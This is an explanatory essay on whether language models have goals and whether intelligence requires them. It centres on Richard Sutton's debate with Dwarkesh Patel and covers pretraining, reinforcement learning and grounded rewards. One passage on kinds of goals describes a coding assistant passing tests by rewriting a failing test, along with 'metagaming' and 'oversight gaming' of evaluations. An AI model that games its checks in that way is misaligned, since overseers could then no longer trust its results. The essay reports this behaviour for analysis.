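# Can language models have goals without feedback from an environment, and does intelligence require goals?

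## What is the dispute, and which models does it concern?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge quantities of text and then generates text one small piece at a time. Systems built on such models now write software, prove theorems and operate computers, and people routinely describe them as trying to do these things. Researchers disagree about whether that description is literally true. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. He holds that language models have no substantive goals, and that a system without goals is not intelligent.

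Sutton made this case in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton suggests that language models lack goals. Patel disagrees, and when Sutton asks what the goal is, he answers, "Next token prediction." (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Sutton replies, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He says that tokens arrive and that predicting them does not influence them. Patel grants that the goal is not about the external world, but Sutton still rejects it, saying that next-token prediction is "not a substantive goal".

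The dispute is about two claims. The first is that language models have no substantive goals, meaning goals about what happens in the world rather than about predicting it accurately. The second is that intelligence requires goals, for which Sutton cites the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together the claims entail that language models are not intelligent, but a person can accept either one and reject the other. Whether the first claim is true depends partly on which models one means, because next-token prediction is only the first of several kinds of training that the models of 2026 go through.

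### Pretraining

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens. At each position in a text, the model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting network, before any further training, is called a base model.

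The quantity that this procedure reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective the other way up, as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise.

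Suppose the text is "the cat sat down". The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.25 after "the", "sat" 0.5 after "the cat", and "down" 0.8 after "the cat sat". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (1.39, 0.69 and 0.22), which is 0.77. If a change to the weights raises the probability of "cat" to 0.4 and leaves the others the same, the loss falls to 0.61. It would reach zero only if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1, which is not possible on ordinary text because most sentences can continue in more than one way. If "sat" follows "the cat" in half of the cases in the corpus and "slept" follows it in the other half, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss therefore favours matching the frequencies in the text and does not measure which continuation would be better.

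During pretraining, the model's output has no effect on the text it sees next. Even if the model had put nearly all its probability on "ran" after "the cat", the next position would still have given it "the cat sat". *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) discusses a practical drawback of this arrangement. In training, the model always continues from the correct preceding text, while in use it continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Read literally, Sutton's remark that predicting tokens does not influence them is an accurate description of pretraining.

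### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns in a loop. It receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation from its environment, which is the name for whatever lies on the other side of the exchange. Sutton describes this stream of sensation, action and reward as running on for the agent's whole life, and intelligence as altering the actions so as to increase the rewards. The rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is the agent's policy, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for an action $a$ in a situation $s$. Training changes the policy so as to increase the expected total of future rewards,

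$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The simplest case is an agent with two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives nothing. A policy that presses each button half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 per press. After some presses, the training procedure shifts probability towards the rewarded button, and when the policy presses that button nine times in ten, the expected reward is 0.9. The agent has no file of correct answers to copy, so it can only learn which button gives the reward by pressing them.

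The reward can be anything. In Sutton's examples, a chess program's reward is for winning, and a squirrel's has to do with nuts. When the reward comes late, as in chess, many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out. Capturing a piece raises the estimate, and that rise immediately reinforces the move.

Language models fit this scheme. In Srivastava and Aggarwal's formulation, the situation is the prompt plus all the tokens produced so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible token. A base model therefore already has the form of a policy, but it lacks a reward and any experience of what its own choices lead to.

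### After pretraining

Further training, or post-training, turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with more imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers apply the same cross-entropy loss to example conversations that show how an assistant ought to respond. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, describes one such stage in detail. The examples contained 44.5 billion tokens, but only the 27.0 billion on the assistant's side of the conversation, about 61%, counted towards the loss. The model received the system instructions, users' messages and tool output as context, but was not trained at this stage to predict them.

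Training on human preferences comes next in the standard sequence that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version. Without it, Srivastava and Aggarwal explain, the model can drift into gibberish that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, direct preference optimisation, which drops the reward model and converts the preferences directly into a supervised loss. Developers can run this method on a fixed file of comparisons, so the model need not act at all. Even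 with reinforcement learning, the feedback concerns only whether a person would approve of a response, not what happened when somebody relied on it.

With verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces human judgment. The check may compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or run tests on a program it has written. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls this the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25, so the procedure makes the tokens of the four successful attempts more likely and those of the other twelve less likely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the chip maker Nvidia, describes training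 with 16 attempts per sample, each of up to 48,000 tokens at first and 64,000 later. A single check of the final result may therefore be the only feedback on tens of thousands of choices, whereas pretraining supplies a separate target for every token. The method also depends on earlier training, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, stresses.

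Tool use gives a model something closer to an environment in the ordinary sense. The model outputs a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. A command can change a file or a database, and the model's next output then depends on that change. Developers can include this loop in reinforcement learning, as the Nemotron team did for terminal use, software engineering, web search and general tool-calling, alongside mathematics and chat.

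### Which models lack environmental feedback

Environmental feedback here means information about the results of a system's own actions, when that information changes the system's behaviour. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning provide none, but the leading models of 2026 have had much more training than that. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, the company trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, through which they learn to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training", with crowd workers who select preferred responses, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip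 preference training when they build agents or models for checkable reasoning. Still, a model that people use in 2026 as an assistant or coding agent has almost certainly had some training on the results of its own output.

So the phrase "without feedback from an environment" strictly describes only base models and models whose training after that stage was all imitation. Sutton now draws a similar line. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, in 2026 he criticized "ordinary" generative AI but listed the coding agent Claude Code and the theorem prover AlphaProof among systems capable of true discovery, because they have some way of evaluating what they produce. He was discussing creativity, so this doesn't show that he thinks Claude Code has goals, but it suggests that he would not call it a mere next-token predictor.

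Feedback can change a system's behaviour through its weights or through its context, the text it is currently continuing from. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects that a language model's "weights never change" once it is in use. Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, allows that new context changes the model's state. He also accepts one partial exception on the weights, the code editor Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model from batches of user data. If only a change of weights counts, nearly all models stop receiving environmental feedback at release. If a change of context also counts, an agent still receives feedback in use, for example when it runs a test, gets an error message and then outputs different code.

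The other complication is that not all the training text comes from people. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. The sources include synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and, subject to users' settings, interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. The summary covers all stages of training together, so it does not show how much of this data is used in pretraining. If a substantial part is, then a base model of 2026 imitates earlier models trained with reinforcement learning, as well as people. Such imitation is still not feedback on the base model's own actions, but it makes a recent base model a less clean test of what a model can learn from human text alone.

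### Three things people call a model's goal

Patel and Sutton both use the word "goal" without saying whose goal they mean or where in the system to look for it. At least three things are called goals, and a single coding assistant can illustrate all of them.

- Its **training objective** is the quantity that the training procedure increases or decreases by changing the weights. For the coding assistant this was first the cross-entropy loss on a body of text, and later the share of automatic tests that its programs passed.
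- An **assigned goal** is an outcome that a user or operator asks for. Someone tells the assistant to make a shop's checkout page load faster.
- A **learned goal** is an outcome that the trained system itself tends to bring about. After its training on tests, the assistant may tend to produce working programs. It may instead tend to get tests to pass by whatever means are available, including rewriting a test that fails.

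In an easy case, all of these tendencies make the page faster and pass the tests, so nobody can tell from the result which one the training produced. When the tests are poor, the tendencies lead to different results. OpenAI measures something close to this. The OpenAI system card uses the term "metagaming" for cases in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and not only about the task. A narrower term, "oversight gaming", covers cases in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is supposed to mean. An instance of either is some evidence of a gap between the assigned goal and the learned one, but not proof, because one passage of reasoning about graders may not reflect a stable tendency.

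Once these senses of "goal" are separated, Patel and Sutton seem to contradict each other less directly in their exchange of September 2025. When Patel answered "next token prediction", he named a training objective, which base models do have. Sutton replied that you cannot attribute a goal to a system that just sits there predicting, which is better read as denying that the trained system has a learned goal about the world. Patel then brought up models that perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton conceded that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof and is "in some way given that goal". He did not say in which way. He could have meant that somebody posed the problem, which would make it an assigned goal, or that training rewarded correct proofs. A base model has had no such reward, and it does not reliably pursue assigned goals, since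 it may continue a request with a second request instead of an answer. The two men actually disagree about whether a base model has any learned goals.

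## Why does Richard Sutton say language models have no substantive goals?

Sutton made his argument in parts during the 2025 interview, between exchanges about infants, squirrels and chess programs. The steps below all come from Patel's transcript, but their numbering and order are a reconstruction.

1. A substantive goal is about what happens in the world, so a system that pursues one must do things that change what happens.
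2. A model that predicts the next token does not change which token comes next.
3. A goal also makes some actions right and others wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward.
4. When a language model replies to somebody, nothing in its set-up defines the right reply. Its training data show only what a person did in a similar situation.
5. A system that really predicts events changes when something unexpected happens.
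6. A language model does not change when a user's response is unexpected.
7. Therefore, language models have no substantive goals.

Steps 1 and 2 alone would show that next-token prediction is not a substantive goal. Steps 3 and 4 make the broader claim that a language model in conversation has no goal of any kind, because no reply counts as better than another. Step 3 relies on what Sutton calls the reward hypothesis. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way by ignoring* describes this as the principle that every goal comes down to maximising a single numerical reward. Readers who accept the hypothesis will find step 4 nearly true by definition for a model without a reward, but those who reject it will need a further argument.

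Steps 5 and 6 are, strictly speaking, about prediction. When Patel points out that you can ask a model what a user is likely to say next, Sutton agrees that it will answer well but denies that it has a prediction "in the substantive sense", because it will not adjust if the user says something else. He may not have meant this as part of his argument about goals, but he does connect the two. He thinks an agent that learns continually needs some way to tell, during its normal activity, what was right, and that only a goal provides one.

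The steps also describe a model at different stages. Step 2 is true of pretraining but false of a model in use, which continues from its own earlier output and may influence a reader. Steps 4 and 6 are about a model in use. During pretraining, a language model gets something like a right answer at every position, and its weights change when it gives that answer a low probability. So no single stage has all the defects Sutton lists.

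### Influence, correctness and surprise

Sutton doesn't distinguish between three conditions a system might have to meet to have a goal. The first is influence, meaning the system's output changes what happens next. The second is a standard of correctness, meaning something in the world makes an action right or wrong. The third is learning from surprise, meaning the system changes when events contradict its expectations.

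A few cases show that a system can meet only some of these conditions. The weather forecaster in the table only issues forecasts and revises her methods when a forecast turns out wrong. In this example, AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, has finished training, so its weights stay the same while it plays.

| System | Influence | Standard of correctness | Learning from surprise |
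|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes: it turns on the heating and the room warms up | Yes: the room is at the set temperature or it is not | No |
| Weather forecaster who keeps learning | No: the forecast does not change the weather | Yes: the next day's weather | Yes |
| AlphaZero with frozen weights | Yes: each move changes the position | Yes: the rules settle who has won | No |
| Base model during pretraining | No | Disputed: the actual next token, which usually records what a person wrote | Yes: its weights change |
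| Base model in use | Yes: its output becomes part of the text | None, unless a user supplies one | No change of weights, only of context |

If influence and a standard of correctness are enough for a substantive goal, the thermostat has one. That would make having a goal a much smaller achievement than Sutton intends when he calls it "the essence of intelligence".

The forecaster is a harder case for Sutton, because she closely resembles a base model during pretraining. Both predict, find out what came next and adjust, and neither affects what comes next. Sutton accepts that predicting the world has ground truth, because you predict and then see what happens. Patel asks whether next-token prediction isn't the same thing. Sutton replies that the next token is an action, because it is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

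This is correct for a model in use, but during pretraining the model isn't talking to anybody. It predicts the next token in the text it receives, and it can be right or wrong about something real, just as someone forecasting the wording of tomorrow's newspaper can. Step 4 still seems right in a narrower sense, because pretraining supplies a standard for predicting text but no standard for choosing what to write.

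Sutton uses infants to show why this matters. Nobody gives a baby examples of how to move its eyes or its tongue. It tries things and sees what happens, and it can keep doing so all its life. A language model learns from examples of the right output, which "will never be available during its normal life", so it has nothing to judge its output by once the examples stop. Patel answers that people learn from examples in school, and that hunters in the Arctic had to copy their elders to learn how to catch and prepare a seal. Sutton agrees about the seal but calls such imitation a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. Even if he is right about how animals get a standard that works outside training, there may be other ways to get one.

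### Must a system with a goal keep learning?

Learning from surprise is the hardest of the three conditions to defend. Suppose DeepMind enters the frozen AlphaZero in a tournament. At each turn the program searches through continuations, estimates how likely each one is to end in a win, and uses those estimates to pick its move. When an opponent makes an unusual move, AlphaZero responds to the new position, but its weights stay the same. If somebody finds a line of play that beats it, a similar line may beat it again the next day.

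If a system must learn while in use to have a goal, this program does not have the goal of winning. That is hard to believe, because ending its training stopped it from improving but left it playing exactly as it would have at the end of training, when it did meet that condition.

Sutton doesn't talk as if he believes it either. In the interview he describes AlphaZero as "content and patient" when it sacrifices pieces for a better position. This is weak evidence, since he doesn't say whether he means the program during or after training. He also listed AlphaZero among the systems capable of true discovery, as The Decoder reported in 2026, and not all of the listed systems keep learning after release.

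Sutton has a better reason for wanting agents to learn during use, which he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's interview, he explains it as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent's mind, if only because it contains other minds. What an agent learned beforehand is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by finding out what particular clients and colleagues want, which no training could have covered. An office assistant that couldn't learn this way would keep making the same mistakes about the same client, whereas a chess program can keep winning without further learning because chess is a small world with known rules.

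On this account, though, an agent can have goals without learning, but it must learn in order to achieve them. Javed's example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of how their body is positioned, fits this reading. They can't walk at first, and they learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet, but they presumably have the goal of walking throughout.

Patel and Sutton also disagree about what counts as learning. Patel objects that models already correct themselves within their context. He describes a model that begins a mathematics problem one way, writes that the approach is wrong and starts again. Sutton answers that the model still makes no changes on the basis of what happens. That is a fair reply to this example, because the model has only revised its own working and nothing has happened outside it. A coding agent that rewrites a program after an error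 message is a harder case for Sutton, because the message is a result of the agent's own action.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which Sutton wrote with his former student David Silver, defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. A footnote adds that the adaptation may happen by any means, such as updating a network's weights or "adapting in-context based on feedback from the environment". By that definition, even a coding agent with fixed weights can learn from experience while somebody is using it.

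This fits badly with his objection, in the Sequoia interview, that a language model's weights never change while the model is in use. He insists on changes to the weights because that is how the model formed its concepts, and he wants that process to continue. That is a good reason to think that learning in context is limited, but not that it doesn't count as learning.

### Grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton's paper also gives the clearest account of the standard of correctness Sutton would accept. They call a reward grounded when it comes from the environment as a result of the agent's actions. They contrast this with "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges the agent's proposed action before anyone has seen its effects. Training on human preferences usually relies on prejudgement.

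Silver and Sutton use a cake recipe as one example. Suppose an assistant can propose a familiar recipe or an odd one. An expert who only reads the recipes scores the familiar one 8 out of 10 and the odd one 5. People who bake and eat the cakes give the familiar one 6 and the odd one 9. Training on the expert's scores makes the assistant more likely to propose the familiar recipe, while training on the eaters' scores makes it more likely to propose the odd one. No matter how long developers train on the expert's scores, the assistant will not learn that the odd cake tastes better. Silver and Sutton call this a ceiling, because an agent cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

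Grounded rewards can come from people, as the eaters' do, or from automatic measurements. Silver and Sutton treat users as part of the agent's environment and compare them to the people in a dog's life. They say the dog learns entirely from experience, which includes its interactions with people. A report that a headache has eased is grounded, and so are resting heart rate, exam results and measurements of carbon dioxide. Each depends on what the agent's action did, so a grounded reward requires the agent to affect its environment and also supplies a standard for judging its actions.

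A grounded goal also doesn't have to originate with the agent. In the scheme that Silver and Sutton sketch, a user asks for something broad, such as help getting fit. A neural network turns the request into a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction corrects the reward if it is based on the wrong things. A person assigns the goal, and the world determines how well the agent is doing. So Sutton can't mean that a goal is substantive only if the system came up with it alone, which fits his remark to Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary".

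Verifiable rewards meet much of this description, since a program actually passes or fails a test. Silver and Sutton say the transition to learning from experience includes coding agents that learn from running their code. They also include AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

The objection to such training is that the worlds are narrow and people build them. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel tries to state Sutton's case as persuasively as he can, and calls these training environments "human furnished playgrounds". Javed makes a similar complaint about synthetic data, which software generates for training. He asks who would produce it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday.

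That is a reasonable worry about whether the method can keep growing, but it has less bearing on whether language models have goals. People also invented the rules of chess, yet Sutton says a chess program is rewarded for winning.

### Can a language model be given a goal?

Sutton conceded that a model can be given the goal of finding a proof, but he treated mathematics as an exception. In his view, mathematics consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, which is computation and resembles ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn by acting what its actions do in the physical world.

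This distinction explains why skill at proofs is poor evidence of knowledge about the world, but not why goals should be confined to mathematics. If a proof checker can make finding a proof a goal, then a set of tests should be able to make writing a working program a goal, and a shop's sales figures could do the same for selling more. Sutton now appears to accept the case of programs. In The Decoder's report of his June 2026 remarks, he says that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, and that a clear goal can supply the evaluation. The examples include a checkmate, a formally valid proof and a successful program run. So his claim must be that prediction alone doesn't give a language model a goal, rather than that a language model is the wrong sort of thing to have one.

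Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add the experience. He suggested that pretraining gives the model a prior, a reasonable first guess about how to approach problems, which rewards can improve. Sutton replied that it isn't a prior, because a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and in the language model framework there is no truth about what to say.

In his essay, Patel points out that developers used rewards to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argues that they could not have done this from scratch, because a model that hadn't learned from human text would never have produced a success to reward. He also regards imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, but his main argument doesn't depend on this.

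A model's starting success rate strongly affects whether training has any successes to reinforce. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one success. That chance falls to about 0.0016% if the model solves the problem once in a million attempts.

Patel has the stronger argument here. Sutton is right that pretraining does not define a correct action, but a prior can form before the truth it is about is available. Once developers add a reward, the model's existing probabilities become a first guess about what will earn it, and that guess can be good or bad.

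Sutton also replied that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but in practice researchers get locked into it and methods that scale better overtake them. Patel grants some of this, since AlphaZero became stronger than AlphaGo without starting from human games as AlphaGo had, but AlphaGo was already superhuman. Which method wins in the long run is a separate question from whether the resulting system has goals.

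In the essay, Patel is closer to Sutton on that question than he was in the interview. He writes that developers first made a base model "that does pure imitation learning" and then used reinforcement learning to make it "a coherent agent with goals and self-awareness". If reinforcement learning gave the model those goals, then the base model didn't have them, or at least not in the same sense. Patel had earlier suggested next-token prediction as a goal the base model did have.

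The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it reasonable that a system which learns continually from the world might turn out better than a language model, but he objects to Sutton's reasoning in the interview as a form of essentialism. In his view, Sutton declares that language models can never do something because they lack some property, and doesn't change his mind when people point to models that do it and often have the property too.

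The charge is fair when applied to Sutton's use of the word "substantive". He agrees that a model can correctly answer a question about what a user will say but denies that the answer is a substantive prediction, so no score on a test of prediction could change his mind. Patel similarly complains that Sutton defines "world model" by the process he thinks is necessary to build one, rather than by what a system can do with it. But other parts of Sutton's case are open to evidence. Anyone with access to a model can check whether its weights change after a surprising conversation. Sutton also changes his verdict about creativity when a system gains a way to check its own output, which he would not do if he thought language models were inherently incapable.

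### What Sutton has said in 2026

In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton said that an intelligent agent "has to be able to tell herself that it's doing well", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The agent itself must therefore have access to a standard of success, which is stricter than requiring that one exist somewhere in the world. AlphaZero meets this requirement even after it has stopped learning, since its estimate of its chances of winning still rises and falls during a game. A base model does not, because its probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is rather than how well the model is doing. A coding agent that runs tests as it works partly meets the requirement, as it can evaluate its progress on whatever the tests cover.

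Sutton also wants agents to set some of their own goals. He proposes a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge", which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes as a form of reinforcement learning in which every component learns continually. An option is roughly a learned way of behaving that achieves some smaller aim. The agent picks a feature of its experience, sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about, learns an option that solves the problem, and then learns what tends to happen when it uses the option. At MIT, Sutton illustrated this with a video of a baby going from toy to toy, apparently working out whether it could make a sound happen again.

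He repeated the point at the World AI Conference in July. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton wants to leave defining these smaller problems entirely to the agent. He added in an interview with 金 (2026) at the same event, published in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that a baby leaves a toy once it has nothing more to learn from it, and that an agent could treat its own learning progress as an internal reward.

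The agent creates its own smaller problems, but in pursuit of a reward it did not choose. There is also little to test yet. Sutton told the MIT audience that he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because neural networks still can't reliably learn new things without losing old ones. That problem is part of the reason for Oak Lab, a company whose founding Nichols (2026) reported in July in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that, when announcing the company, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas.

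Sutton has become somewhat more accommodating toward language models themselves. He told 金 that he was disappointed by the industry's years of concentration on human data, but that the arrival of agents lets the field explore learning from experience again. He told Sequoia that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it and learning "should be friends", whereas he had told Patel that language models can't have a prior. He also called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". That estimate is hard to reconcile with his 2025 statement that a system without goals is not intelligent, unless he thinks a system can have one part of intelligence without being intelligent.

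He still says that having a goal is a central part of the mind, but the disagreement in the Sequoia interview is mostly about what happens after release. Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and post-training too, as long as the model doesn't then stop learning. Letting the model keep learning would not resolve the complaint about goals. A developer could let a base model go on updating its weights on every message it receives, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. The model would keep learning from surprise, but nothing would make one of its replies better than another.

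## Is predicting the next token a goal in the way that maximising reward is?

Patel compares imitation to reinforcement learning with one-token episodes. In his account, the model guesses the next token, gets a reward "in proportion to how well it predicted the true token", and then a new episode begins. If this is right, pretraining gives a base model the reward it seems to lack, in trillions of small amounts, and predicting the next token looks like a goal in the same sense as winning at chess.

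### One token as an episode

Suppose that the actual next token at some position in a training text is $y$. The model samples a token $a$ from its probabilities $P_\theta$ and receives a reward of 1 if $a = y$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is simply $P_\theta(y)$. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, which is the gradient. The standard formula for it weights every possible token by its probability and its reward:

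$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_a P_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a) = P_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y)$$

Every term except the one for $y$ drops out, because every other token has zero reward. Pretraining instead lowers the cross-entropy loss, so at the same position it follows $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y)$. At any single position, the two methods push the weights in the same direction, but the push from the reward is only $P_\theta(y)$ times as large.

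That factor matters most when the model is badly wrong. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes up the actual token's score. This is $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $p(1-p)$ for the reward, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token.

| Probability of the actual token | Push from cross-entropy | Expected push from the reward |
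|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The reward is weak in the last row because the model samples the right token only once in 100 attempts. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 50,000 attempts at a typical position to earn its first reward. Pretraining avoids this problem because it uses the actual token whether or not the model would have guessed it.

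*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same relationship in tasks such as mathematics problems, where a checker marks a whole answer right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $p$, while maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy training, maximises $\log p$. The paper expands the logarithm as

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

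where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts in a row all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning works only on the first term, the chance that a single attempt fails. The later terms matter most when success is rare, and leaving them out is what makes the reward's push so small on hard problems. The paper proposes a training method that restores more of these terms as the model makes more attempts. In code the change is one line: the procedure divides by the average reward on the problem, so that a rare success counts for more. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect in the same way, as a factor of one over the success rate.

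Patel doesn't say exactly what the reward is. If it is the probability the model assigned to the actual token, the gradient is the same as for the all-or-nothing reward. If it is the logarithm of that probability, and the "action" is the whole list of probabilities instead of one sampled token, then maximising reward is the same as minimising cross-entropy. Patel's claim is true on this second reading.

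On that reading, though, every forecaster is a reinforcement learner. A weather service could pay its forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to the weather that occurred, and she still wouldn't be aiming to bring about any particular weather. Sutton calls the reward function arbitrary, so he can't easily object that this reward is strange. But his hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising a reward doesn't imply that whatever a training procedure maximises is a goal.

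### Matching the text or picking the likeliest token

The all-or-nothing reward and cross-entropy also differ in which model they count as best. Suppose a certain passage continues with token A in 70% of the training texts and with token B in the other 30%. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A, with the rest on B. The expected reward for guessing correctly is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

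which is highest at $q = 1$. A model that always says A earns 0.7 on average, and one that says A 70% of the time earns only 0.58. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.611 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones). At $q = 0.99$ the loss is 1.389, and at $q = 1$ it is infinite, because the model has then ruled out something that happens 30% of the time.

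So the reward makes A the right thing to say and cross-entropy does not, which gives some support to Sutton's view that pretraining sets no standard for what to say. A user can still get A every time from a model with accurate probabilities by setting the software to output the likeliest token, but then the preference for A comes from the user's setting. Nobody can recover the 30% from a model that has learned always to say A.

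Predicting the next token and maximising reward don't conflict when a question has only one right answer, because the best possible model under either objective gives that answer every time. Ordinary text rarely has only one possible continuation, but most checkable mathematics problems have only one right answer, so researchers can replace one objective with the other on those problems without changing what counts as success.

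In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text with almost the same reward as in Patel's comparison. They began with a 14-billion-parameter model that already wrote out its reasoning, and used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions as the text. A small model first filtered out the positions that were easy to predict. At each position chosen from the rest, the larger model wrote eight separate chains of reasoning about what might come next, each ending in a prediction. A prediction earned 1 if it matched the text and 0 otherwise.

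Dong and colleagues measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. On the easiest of three groups of test positions, the new model got 45.11% right, against 41.60% for the original model when it output its most likely token without reasoning. On the hardest group, the figures were 23.75% and 20.43%. When the original model had to reason first, its accuracy fell to 3.31% on the easiest group and 1.41% on the hardest, so before the training it could not use reasoning to improve its predictions.

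The two kinds of training also produced different results in practice. The original model scored 51.2 on a separate set of questions with checkable answers, and the reward-trained model scored 56.3. When Dong and colleagues gave the original model more ordinary next-token training on the same mathematics texts, its score fell to 10.7. The drop may be due more to the starting model than to the objectives, because ordinary training on finished solutions could teach a model to stop reasoning before it answers.

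The experiment is useful for judging Patel's claim because it separates having a reward from having an effect on the world. The model has a reward, a single best guess at each position and episodes much longer than one token. It learns to write reasoning that leads to better guesses, so its earlier output affects its later output within an episode. But its guesses can't change the mathematics text, which was written beforehand. Sutton's remark that predicting tokens doesn't influence them therefore applies to this model as much as to an ordinary base model. His argument depends on that lack of influence, so adding a reward doesn't answer it.

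### Steering the text and preparing for it

In reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it, so the first tokens of a successful proof become more likely partly because they led to the proof's success. Pretraining doesn't give tokens credit for what follows from them.

Suppose A in the example above is the first word of a well-known nursery rhyme, and B is the first entry in a list of telephone numbers. The model's total loss is 2 nats on the rest of the rhyme and 60 nats on the rest of the list. A system that could choose which text it had to predict would choose the rhyme every time. During pretraining, the model gets the rhyme in 70% of cases and the list in 30%, whatever it predicts at the fork. Its prediction there therefore doesn't affect its average loss on the rest of the text, which is $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 60 = 19.4$ nats, so its best prediction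 at the fork is still 70/30.

Now suppose the model's own choice at the fork did determine the text. If it chose the rhyme with probability $q$, its expected later loss would be $2q + 60(1-q)$, and training on that loss would push $q$ towards 1. The model would learn to steer, that is, to make the text that follows easier to predict.

Patel is therefore right that the episodes in pretraining are effectively one token long, but their length matters little. A developer could treat a whole book as one episode and add up the rewards from every page. The later rewards would add up to the same total whatever the model predicted on page one, so they would give no reason to prefer one prediction to another.

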